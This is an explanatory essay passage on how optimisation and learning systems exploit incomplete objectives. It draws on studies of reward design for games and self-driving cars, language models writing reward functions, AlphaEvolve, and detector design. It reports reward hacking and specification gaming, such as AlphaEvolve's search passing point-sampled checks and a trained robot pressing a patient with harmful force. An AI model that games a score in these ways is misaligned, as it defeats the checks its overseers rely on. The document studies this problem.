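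Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's reasons for gaps in contracts may also explain why designers leave constraints unstated. The people who draft a contract may fail to think of a circumstance. They may decide that further thought isn't worth the effort, as a designer might with a thickness limit. Or they may be unable to describe a condition clearly enough for a court to check, just as an optical designer may recognise a bad lens shape but be unable to define one. Some gaps are deliberate, because the parties expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty objectives are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to define the right reward for each.

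Incomplete contracts nevertheless work fairly well between people. Suppose a robot earns a reward for every box it carries across a room, and somebody later puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A worker paid by the box would walk around it, even if the contract didn't cover vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that law and custom add an implied term against breaking things to the worker's written contract. A worker who ignores that term may have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed. Nothing adds such terms to an evolutionary algorithm's fitness function.

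Implied terms depend on the setting, so a programmer cannot copy them into the objective once and for all. The lens that won the quartet contest was one that designers would not normally offer a client. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, the worker should probably let the vase break.

### When an omission does no harm

Every objective leaves something out, but many searches still return sensible results. For example, Deaven and Ho found the buckyball using an energy formula that was badly wrong at short distances.

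In the simplest harmless case, a quantity has no effect on the score. Selection doesn't push it in either direction, although random changes may still move it. After 250 random changes of 1 mm each, a thickness would typically be about 16 mm from where it started, far less than 20 metres. If the value is inconvenient, the designer can reset it afterwards without changing the score.

Omitting a quantity is also harmless when good values of it go with good scores, as they do for the distance between atoms in Brenner's carbon formula. Neth gives an example with two attributes, x and y, which cannot be negative and whose sum cannot exceed 5. Utility is x + 2y, so a search that maximises y alone reaches y = 5 and x = 0, which is also the best state overall. But good values and good scores that go together among ordinary candidates may not do so among extreme ones. This is one form of Goodhart's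 law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

An encoding can also exclude the bad values, as the Laval group's binary strings excluded very thick elements. The strictest version holds every attribute the objective omits at its present value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a suitably chosen objective then matches true utility, so every gain in the score is a real gain. They admit that this is hard to do when the omitted attributes are many and unknown.

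A weak search, or one that stops early, may never reach the region where the omission matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when a search wastes no resources and stays close to its starting point, a better score also means higher utility, provided the objective includes the attributes that currently contribute most to utility for the resources they use. Neth points out that stopping in time requires somebody to notice that the results are getting worse. A lens designer can check a drawing after every generation, but a geophysicist with field data has no correct map to compare with and would have to rely on the maps looking wrong.

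Economists make a related case for weaker incentives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on teachers, whose pupils' test results are easier to measure than their own teaching of creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may be better than a bonus for test results, because the bonus would draw teachers' effort away from work the tests don't measure.

### What stronger search changes

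These conditions suggest that an incomplete specification can work well for years and then fail when somebody uses a better algorithm. Cross and colleagues offer a way to calculate this effect. They represent the strength of a search by a number k. In one version, if all outcomes start out equally likely, the search selects each with probability proportional to e^(k × score). At k = 0 the search picks at random, and as k grows it concentrates on the outcomes with the highest score.

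One of their examples is a railway junction with two switches, where one of the four settings makes two trains collide and the objective wrongly gives that setting the best score. Extend this to 20 switches, which allow about a million settings. Suppose that a single setting causes a crash and has a score of 1.0 by mistake, while every other setting is safe and correctly scores 0.9. The probability of a crash is then:

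| Strength of search k | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 50 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 76% |
| 200 | 99.8% |

An engineer who tested this objective a hundred times at k = 50 would almost certainly see no crash and might conclude it was safe. The same objective at k = 200 would produce a crash nearly every time. Semblance and fitted energy formulas may have good records for a similar reason.

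The first theorem still applies after a repair if the objective leaves out at least one attribute, so adding one missing attribute may only move the damage to another. If the website's designers add diversity to their objective, well-being still falls to zero. The addition raises final utility from 14.1 to 17.3, but the best possible value is 20. Punch's physicists had a similar problem after their first repair.

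Stronger search does no such harm where the specification is right about every candidate it allows, because a better score then means a better design. Where the specification is wrong, the three cases include only one direct comparison of weaker and stronger search, between Gagné's two algorithms on the same unlimited encoding. Only the more thorough algorithm produced a giant lens, as the theory predicts. But the algorithms differed in method as well as computing time, so the comparison does not establish which difference mattered.

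## What people and language models leave out when they write an objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes an incomplete objective, so it cannot show how often people leave things out. The anecdotes in the Lehman collection cannot show this either. Some direct measurements of what experts omit come from surgery, where teachers have to describe what they do with their hands.

### Surgeons teaching an emergency operation

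A cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts through the front of the neck into the airway to let the patient breathe. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching the operation at the University of Southern California and transcribed what they said. The same experts then went through a cognitive task analysis, a structured interview that draws out the actions and decisions in a task, as did three more surgeons. The researchers drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps and compared the teaching transcripts with it.

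| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average share left out while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The surgeons left out about 28 of the 46 steps, or 60%. When they mentioned an action, they usually said what to do but not how. They explained how for only 13% of the actions.

*The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) includes a checklist for the same operation, based on interviews with six trauma surgeons. The checklist includes steps that are easy to state when someone asks, such as testing the inflatable cuff on the breathing tube, steadying the windpipe with the non-dominant hand, and confirming the position by touch before cutting the membrane.

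Prompting helped in the 2014 study. The three teachers recalled an average of 20 of the 46 steps before the interviewer prompted them and 31 with prompts, which still left out 15.

The 60% figure depends on how the researchers made the list. If it includes a step that one surgeon considers essential and another does differently, the disagreement is counted as an omission by the second surgeon. The list also lacks any condition that every surgeon takes for granted, because nobody mentions it in an interview, so leaving it out doesn't lower anyone's score. For example, Campbell and colleagues' checklist does not include the requirement that the breathing tube be hollow. This method cannot count the omission of such conditions, which are the ones an automated search is most likely to violate.

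### Whether practice makes steps automatic

Campbell and colleagues attribute the omissions largely to practice. They write that after years of repetition, knowledge becomes automatic and people can no longer consciously access it. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, a later article on training people to care for newborns, similarly describes the omitted knowledge as mostly unconscious. If so, much of what the surgeons left out was tacit knowledge.

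The figures support this only in part. The surgeons could evidently recall the 11 steps they produced when prompted. They may have thought these steps too obvious to mention, or assumed that the learners already knew them. The 15 steps they never mentioned could be automatic, but they could also be steps that these particular surgeons don't use. Campbell and colleagues also remark that even expert surgeons don't perform a cricothyrotomy very often, which somewhat weakens an explanation based on repetition. Surgeons do, however, practise the component skills, such as cutting and holding back tissue, all the time. Neither study compared surgeons with different amounts of experience. That would be a better test, because if the explanation is right, the most practised surgeons should leave out the most.

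Restoring the missing steps seems to help learners. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to two courses on the operation. Both courses had a lecture, a demonstration and guided practice, but one used materials built from the expert interviews. Examiners who did not know which course each person had taken scored everyone on a 19-point checklist. The group taught from the interviews averaged 17.75 points, and the other group averaged 15.14.

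The size of the gap is uncertain for two reasons. The checklist came from the same interviews as the teaching materials, so it tested the steps one group had been taught. That group's instructor was also one of the surgeons interviewed, while the other instructor had not seen the materials. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* tried to separate what such courses contain from how their designers present it, and found that the more specific information accounted for significantly more of the difference than the presentation did.

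Lens designers plausibly omit some of what they know, such as their feeling for a good shape, because practice has made it automatic. This is a poor explanation for the missing limit on thickness, since no client or colleague has ever proposed a 20-metre lens and designers have had no practice in rejecting one.

### Thirty practitioners and a game with four numbers

Researchers in reinforcement learning write objectives as part of their job. They train a program, called an agent, that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function determines how much the agent receives at each step, and the total over a run is roughly equivalent to fitness in an evolutionary algorithm.

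For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people to write a reward function for a simple game. All of them had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a class that covered it in depth. Seventeen were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates, so some of them may not count as experts. Participants received $40 for a one-hour session, and another $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

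In the game, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to be not hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants had to choose four numbers: the rewards for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. A correct answer, which follows directly from the goal, is 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available learning algorithms could learn from these rewards.

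97% wrote something more elaborate, usually to guide the agent towards the water as well. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward function that did not encode the task, so an agent that collected the most reward would not be playing the game as intended.

One participant chose +1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, +0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty, and −1 for both. Booth and colleagues confirm that the best policy under this reward function is to keep drinking for ever, although its ranking of the four situations looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller of the two grids used. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects up to 0.3 per step, or 60 over the game. An agent that plays as intended walks nine steps to the food while hungry (+2.7), eats for about ten steps until it becomes thirsty (+10), and walks nine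 steps back both hungry and thirsty (−9). It earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, or about 26 over the game, even if it never becomes thirsty on the way to the food.

In the study, 83% of participants reasoned by ranking how good each situation was. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time, although the agent maximises the total.

This failure differs slightly from the one Lehman and colleagues describe. The four numbers covered everything that mattered in the game, so the participants hadn't left out an attribute but had chosen bad weights. Many of them did overlook the hardest layout, in which food and water were in opposite corners. Twenty-five of the 30 reward functions worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite ones, so 11 people had written an objective that worked only in the easier layouts.

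The experiment also suggests that an objective that works well with one search method may not work well with another. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different reward functions for the game and ranked the functions by how well the agents played. Then they lowered the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards, from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a smaller comparison of four learning algorithms, using 107 reward functions, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

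People who design by trial and error can easily fit their objective to the algorithm they happen to use. Of the 22 participants whose choices could be checked, 15 had tried and dropped a reward function that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than their final one. One participant dropped a reward function that scored 138,092 in favour of one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

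All of this evidence comes from a single toy game whose true goal was known and easy to state. Designers of lenses or driving software seldom have that advantage, so the failure rate on real tasks could be higher. But real projects last longer than an hour, which gives a team more chances to notice problems such as an agent that only drinks.

### Published reward functions for self-driving cars

Some of the same researchers had already examined objectives from finished projects. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, 13 of them from leading conferences and journals in robotics or machine learning. They studied ten in detail and wrote to the researchers behind them for information missing from the papers. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function and related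 settings.

Their simplest test compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Anybody would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate the total reward for both, and in seven of those nine the crash scored higher.

Suppose a reward function for a self-driving car gives 10 points per kilometre and deducts 30 for a collision. On a 10 km trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 30 = 20 points, while a parked car scores zero. Raising the penalty to 150 points lowers the crash score to −100, which is worse than staying parked. But a completed trip scores 100, so driving breaks even with parking when half of all trips end in a crash, or one crash every 15 km. To make driving score worse than parking whenever it causes more than one crash in 500,000 km, the penalty would have to be about five million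 points.

Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even rate for all nine reward functions. Even the strictest would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

Three caveats apply to these figures. One of the nine projects was a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't apply. Knox and colleagues also added up rewards without discounting, while nearly all the papers discounted later rewards during training. And a designer might have kept the penalty low on purpose, because an agent that drives badly and is penalized heavily for every crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk but suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

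Everybody knows that a parked car is better than a crashed one, so this result is close to what Lehman and colleagues mean by implicit knowledge. The designers surely thought about collisions, but they probably didn't think to compare a crash with not driving at all, because a parked car is of no interest to someone trying to teach it to drive.

The audit also considers missing attributes. Knox and colleagues list eight that a driving objective should probably include: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside. If the objective rewards progress but omits the passengers' experience, a car may learn to accelerate and brake violently. Regulators' statistics are narrow too. Miles per collision, for example, covers only distance and collisions.

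Thirteen of the 19 papers instead added a reward for a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, never changing lanes or steering straight ahead. Each of these is a driver's rule of thumb with its exceptions left out. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. An expert who tries to fill a gap in an objective with a simple rule can therefore leave new gaps, much as McCarthy's rule about rowboats needs one exception after another.

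Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published work, and they suggest that the designers had already corrected any such faults. In all eight cases where researchers explained how they arrived at their reward function, they had adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably, which would have exposed any spectacular failure. The audit therefore shows only the faults that remained after this process, not how many the designers made at the start.

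### Requirements that a prompt leaves unsaid

Language models are trained on a great deal of expert writing, so they might supply some of the conditions that people forget. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet unstated requirements when explaining computer code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they assembled 20 plausible requirements, such as reminding travellers about visas, that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Every prompt stated only ten of the 20. Programs and a language model checked the answers, and the model's checks agreed with human judgement 95.6% of the time.

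Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by an average of 22.6%, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in more than 98% of its answers. That share was highest for format requirements, such as opening with a summary (70.7%), and lowest for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning about the weather (22.9%).

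That weakness matters to anyone who hopes a model will complete a specification. Training has many chances to teach a formatting habit, because it applies to nearly every answer, but many of the conditions that searches violate matter only in unusual circumstances, such as when two atoms almost touch.

Yang and colleagues also found that unstated requirements were less stable. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. The Laval group's thickness limit may have been lost in a similar way, if it held only because of the encoding that Gagné later changed.

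Models also followed requirements less reliably when a prompt stated many of them. They met 98.7% of requirements that appeared alone in a prompt. When a prompt contained 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but models also did worse on others with no obvious conflict.

These percentages come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, which are several generations old by late 2026. The strongest of the three main models, o3-mini, filled in 44.7% of the gaps, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3, so newer models may well do better. The list of requirements may also be incomplete, because GPT-4o helped compile it by extracting requirements from existing prompts, brainstorming possible failures and analysing mistakes. A condition that neither GPT-4o nor the people who wrote those prompts would think of had little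 chance of being listed. Like the surgeons' gold standard, the list can reveal only omissions that a person or model had already thought of.

### Language models that write reward functions

Writing an objective differs from writing an answer because a search will push the objective to its limits. Since 2023, several groups have had language models write reward functions. In a typical system, the model reads a task description and often the simulator's source code, then writes several candidate reward functions as short programs. The system trains an agent with each one and measures how well each agent performs. The model then revises the best candidate, and the cycle repeats.

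*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, compares six such methods on simulated robots. Earlier work had found that rewards written by models typically produce much better scores than rewards written by people. Individual attempts still vary widely. In one round, a model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed an automatic check, but the resulting success rates ranged from 0 to 89%.

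Two of the researchers also watched recordings and rated each one for completion (whether the robot had done the task) and naturalness (whether it had done it in the expected way). On a set of tasks for human-shaped robots, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. Robots that were supposed to walk or crawl flailed frantically. Of 67 trained agents, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In another set of tasks, where robots assist disabled people, one robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well. But at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

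The benchmark scores, which people had written by hand, left out gentleness just as the language models' objectives did. The researchers showed this by programming two robots directly, without any learning. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much benchmark reward as the trained agents.

Most of the methods also used the benchmark's score to choose among the models' reward functions. Suppose a model had written one reward function that penalised excessive force and another that did not. If the robot trained without the penalty scratched the itch more reliably, the system would have kept that reward function. The study therefore shows that the process as a whole failed to supply the missing condition, but not whether the models never wrote such a condition or the selection discarded it.

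Some methods use a second model to judge images of the robot instead of using the benchmark's score, but images don't show force. Human ratings of completion correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks, where success is easy to see, but at only 0.36 for the assistive tasks and 0.26 for the human-shaped robots. The researchers expect that what people cannot judge from video will also be hard for models. A model had already been scoring recordings in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and nobody noticed until a person looked at them.

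Repeating the cycle brought diminishing returns. The researchers think this is because most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. If so, a term missing from the early versions will probably stay missing.

The naturalness scores are rough because they come from only two raters, both of them authors. The two agreed much less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). This disagreement matters little when a robot rocks in place instead of walking, and the force on the patient's arm is measured without relying on the raters' judgment. The researchers also hypothesize, but did not test, that better methods will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

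### Language models that propose the candidates

In AlphaEvolve, the language model proposes candidates instead of writing the objective, and its general knowledge might keep it from proposing absurd ones. Georgiev and colleagues similarly suggest that a search through programs may favour simple, structured answers, because the mathematical objects worth finding often have short descriptions as programs and countless messy alternatives do not.

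But in the mode they used most, the model writes a program that searches for answers instead of proposing them itself. That program may try millions of candidates in a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, without consulting the model again. The model's sense of what is reasonable shapes the search method, but only the scoring program checks the candidates it finds. In this mode, the language model is no more likely to reject an absurd candidate than a classical evolutionary algorithm is.

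The loopholes that Georgiev and colleagues traced to checking a condition only at separate points fit this account. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a function must be positive for every x, and the scoring program checks it at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

f(x) = 1 − 3 sin²(10πx)

equals 1 at every one of those points, so it passes. Halfway between them it equals −2. Checking ten times as many points would catch this function, but 1 − 3 sin²(100πx) would pass the finer check. A mathematician who picked a function by hand would be unlikely to choose one that oscillates exactly in step with the test. A search that gains from negative values has a reason to find one.

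Other loopholes arose because the set-up included cheap language models, whose unreliable answers the search could exploit. Georgiev and colleagues also mention scoring programs that drew the search towards trivial solutions, and they write that designing a clever scoring program to avoid this is key to new discoveries. They do not say how many of the 67 problems had loopholes.

People sometimes replace an exact condition on purpose to make the search easier, so an objective may differ from the real goal even when its author forgot nothing. One problem asks for cylinders that all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of touching cylinders, with illegal arrangements ruled out, but this doesn't reward a search for getting close. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster. The participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment rewarded drinking for much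 the same reason, to give the learner something to follow.

Another of their experiments suggests that a model may not use relevant published knowledge until someone points it out. A Nikodym set is a collection of points on a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the collection. The goal is to make the set as small as possible. For some two-dimensional grids with q² points, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) of them. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only some multiple of q log q. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is about 94,000 points instead of about a million.

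Georgiev and colleagues then ran the search again, adding to the prompt that a set of the smaller size was possible but not how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and it eventually matched the known result. On a related problem in four dimensions, however, it came close to a published construction without being given the paper. The hint about Nikodym sets described how good a solution could be, not a condition it had to meet, so its effect is only indirect evidence about unstated constraints.

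## When the strange solution is right and the expert is wrong

Experts who reject a solution on sight are sometimes mistaken. Babak Hodjat of Sentient Technologies evolved a set of logical rules that seemed too small for its task, and his team suspected that the search had exploited a fault in the scoring. Lehman and colleagues report that Hodjat's team tested the rules on every possible input, expecting to expose the fault, but every answer was correct.

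### Results that experts thought impossible

Hodjat's task was a multiplexer, a device that passes on one of several signals, chosen by further inputs called the address. The smallest version has two signals, A and B, and a one-digit address. Four rules describe it completely. If the address is 0 and A is 1, output 1; if the address is 0 and A is 0, output 0; and two similar rules cover address 1 and signal B. But three rules are enough if the software tries them in order and stops at the first one that applies. The two rules that output 1 come first, and the last rule outputs 0 whatever the input. By itself the last rule is wrong half the time, but the software reaches it only when 0 is the right answer.

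Hodjat's evolved rules also relied on the order of evaluation, while his team's idea of the smallest possible set probably assumed rules that work in any order. The exhaustive test could settle the matter because a multiplexer has a limited number of possible inputs. For example, a multiplexer with eight signals and a three-bit address has 2,048 possible inputs.

Antoine Cully and his colleagues made a similar mistake about walking. They wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage, so they first evolved a large collection of gaits in simulation. Their algorithm looked for the fastest gait for every combination of six numbers, each the fraction of time that one foot touches the ground. The team thought the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

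This gait met the team's definition of the condition, which excluded the first few tenths of a second, before the robot settled into its stride. It also served the purpose of the collection, since a robot with damaged feet might need it, though it would be useless for a robot with a camera on its back.

Gagné and colleagues told the judges of the 2007 prize competition that their giant quartet lens contradicted the belief that the 1990 contest had found the best possible lenses. Under the 1990 rules they were right, even though the lens was absurd and nobody could use it. Their earlier 59 cm lens apparently beat the winning entry too, so the belief was probably wrong even for lenses of moderate size.

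Experts' unstated assumptions can therefore be wrong. A programmer who had excluded every gait without foot contact would have written a false belief into the specification.

### Computer-designed detectors for gravitational waves

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as black hole collisions. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected one in 2015, sends laser light along two perpendicular 4 km arms and compares the returning beams. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*.

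*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025) describes a search for better detector layouts. Ten mirrors and beamsplitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam) can form more than 100 million layouts, too many to optimise one by one. The team instead built an adjustable template, a grid of beamsplitters with four mirrors around each. A mirror that transmits all light is effectively absent, so a program can change the layout by gradually adjusting numerical settings. A three-by-three grid of beamsplitters has up to 187 of these settings. One choice of settings reproduces Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors.

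The objective was the logarithm of the detector's noise relative to its signal, averaged over 100 frequencies. The team also wrote many engineering limits into the specification. No light path could exceed 4 km, every mirror had to weigh between 10 g and 200 kg, and every optical element lost at least five millionths of the light. Penalties discouraged designs that would overheat a mirror or overload the light detector.

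The search program, Urania, kept a pool of designs and usually picked the better ones for further work. It made small random changes to each chosen design, then improved it with a gradient method, which calculates the direction in which the score rises. It also removed parts that had no effect on the score. Urania keeps a population and favors high scores, as evolutionary algorithms do, though it is not a classical one. The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time, or 170 years on a single processor.

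Krenn and colleagues compared the results with Voyager as planned and with a version whose settings they had optimised for each target. The second comparison is fairer because any remaining gain must come from the layout.

| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain in sensitivity over planned Voyager | Largest gain over optimised Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
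| Mergers of the earliest black holes | 10–30 Hz | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

Average gains over a whole band are smaller. Sensitivity averaged 1.6 times that of the optimised Voyager for supernovae and 4.1 times for neutron-star mergers. A detector 4.1 times as sensitive can observe the same event 4.1 times as far away, so it covers about 69 times the volume of space. The group's later web page, Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, gives a factor of about 50. Rana Adhikari, one of the three researchers, told Quanta Magazine that these ideas would have made LIGO 10 or 15% more sensitive had they been available when it was built. That much lower figure is for the existing observatory, not a new detector designed for one kind of event.

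### Why the designs were hard to understand

Adhikari said he would have called such a design "ridiculous" if his students had brought it to him. The early outputs had no symmetry and far too many parts. In LIGO, separate mirrors recycle the laser power and the signal, but in many of Urania's designs one beamsplitter does both. Most of the designs the team studied also send laser light into the arms from the side instead of through a central beamsplitter, which allows weaker lasers. The general-purpose design uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses one 152-watt laser.

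The team simplified the designs to understand them. They set each mirror to transmit as much or as little light as possible, and kept the new setting if the sensitivity hardly changed. This usually removed most of the lasers. For the neutron-star design, they accepted half the sensitivity to get a simpler layout.

After months of work, the researchers recognised the purpose of a three-kilometre ring that light passes through before it reaches the detector. It probably uses a principle for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had pursued experimentally. The experts did not recognise the principle at first in such an unfamiliar layout. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events in the universe*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, reports that many of the tricks in the designs remain "completely alien" to the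 researchers. Klimesch and Krenn argue in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that scientists will need new analysis tools to make use of such designs.

### From calculation to construction

All of these gains are simulated, and the main objective left out an important source of noise, the jitter that heat causes in mirror coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated this thermal noise for their simplified designs, it was "unacceptably high" in those with very short cavities (pairs of mirrors with light bouncing between them). A longer cavity allows a wider beam, which reduces the noise, so they raised the minimum length from 10 cm to 5 m and optimised the designs again. The general-purpose design still needs better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

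Urania had therefore exploited an omission in its specification, much as the lens and map searches did. Unlike their results, its designs kept an advantage in quantum noise after the repair.

Other engineering problems remain. Two separate lasers must stay exactly in step. This may be beyond current technology, but splitting one laser could avoid the problem. Some designs send intense light onto mirrors weighing only 10 g, which are hard to keep cool. The team also calls for detailed studies of how to control the detectors and how well they tolerate imperfections.

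### An evolved circuit that worked on one chip

Building and testing a design also leaves some questions unanswered. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, using a real chip with internal connections that software can rearrange. Lehman and colleagues report that the circuit did this perfectly after 5,000 generations.

Thompson then disabled the parts of the chip with no connection to the main circuit, assuming they had no effect, but the circuit performed worse. Those parts had apparently influenced the others through subtle electromagnetic coupling, which a human designer would not have considered. The circuit also relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that one chip and worked only at laboratory temperatures.

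The circuit's behaviour was physically real, so an expert would have been wrong to call it impossible, but right to refuse to manufacture it. Customers expect every copy to work, in both summer and winter, and the fitness function included neither requirement. Hodjat's rules also depended on the system that ran them, but every copy of that software presumably evaluates rules in the same order, whereas no two chips are exactly alike.

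### Checks that separate discoveries from absurdities

An expert who objects to a strange result should be able to name the law or limit it breaks. A physicist can explain why carbon atoms cannot all occupy one point. Cully's team could at most have said that a robot needs its feet to walk, which is a habit of robot designers, not a law. The giant lens breaks no physical law, but a designer can name a weight limit it exceeds. A glass cylinder with the same thickness and diameter as the lens's first element would weigh about 13,000 tonnes.

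Any limit the expert names also needs checking, because the one Hodjat's team had in mind didn't apply. An expert who can't name a limit may still be right, since the objection may rest on tacit knowledge.

A second simulation can show whether the score itself is wrong. In *Automated Re-Invention of Six Patented Optical Lens Systems using Genetic Programming*, Koza, Al-Sakran and Jones (2005) evolved eyepieces using a simulator based on educational software, then checked the final designs in a separate commercial program. One of the six designs infringed an existing patent, which is a good sign that it is usable.

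When the team scored designs at fewer frequencies, Urania produced extremely narrow resonances exactly at those frequencies, an absurd result that a finer calculation exposes. Suppose a design is 100 times as sensitive at the ten frequencies scored but no better anywhere else. Its score indicates a hundredfold gain. If the team rescores it at 1,000 frequencies, including the original ten, the average of the logarithms corresponds to a gain of only about 5%.

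The same check is essential when a fast approximation replaces the usual simulator. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict the detector simulator's results. Changing one setting can shift some of these results by up to ten orders of magnitude, so they rechecked the network's designs in the original simulator. However, a second simulation can't reveal a condition that both specifications omit, such as a limit on lens size.

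Small changes to a design often reveal whether its score depends on a coincidence. Robert Feldt's aircraft brakes scored well only when the force overflowed the computer's memory. A slightly smaller force would not have overflowed, and the recorded stress would have jumped from zero to a fatal level.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. In the textbook design, the light sensor on each side controls the opposite wheel, which steers the robot towards the light. Many of the evolved robots spun in loops instead, which looked inefficient. But the spinning robots still worked at motor speeds too high for the textbook design. They were also less affected by differences between individual robots and less likely to get stuck in corners.

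Fragility alone does not make a design absurd, since LIGO itself needs extremely precise tuning. Designs should be tested against changes that a workshop or operator cannot prevent, such as the manufacturing errors that removed the evolved imaging lens's advantage. Krenn and colleagues tested the detectors by randomly changing every setting by up to about 0.1%, then readjusting those that an operator could control, such as laser power. The sensitivity clearly fell, but they judged that the loss was not unreasonable.

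The strongest check is to build the design and test it, which is easy with software. Anyone who gave GenProg's "repaired" sorting program a list of numbers would have seen it return nothing.

Quanta Magazine describes a strange design that passed this check. Photons, or particles of light, are entangled when they share a single quantum state. In the early 1990s, Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues proposed a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted. Mario Krenn's student Sören Arlt later used a computer to search for the best way to do this. The layout it found looked nothing like Zeilinger's, and Krenn was "convinced that it must be wrong". A separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and it worked as intended.

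The gravitational-wave detectors will take much longer to test at full size. LIGO detected its first wave more than 20 years after construction began.

### The cost of accepting nonsense and of forbidding a discovery

A company that accepts an absurd solution usually finds out. For example, an oil company that trusts a false map drills a dry well and knows what the mistake cost. When a constraint forbids a good solution, nobody sees the loss, because the search never returns that solution. If Krenn's team had required laser light to enter through a central beamsplitter, as in LIGO, they would have excluded most of the designs they went on to study. The remaining designs would probably have looked sensible, and nobody would have noticed that the others were missing.

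The 5-metre minimum for cavities also excluded designs, but the team had a calculation to justify it. The only reason to require a central beamsplitter would have been custom. Asking for the reason behind each constraint is an easy way to find those that might block a discovery.

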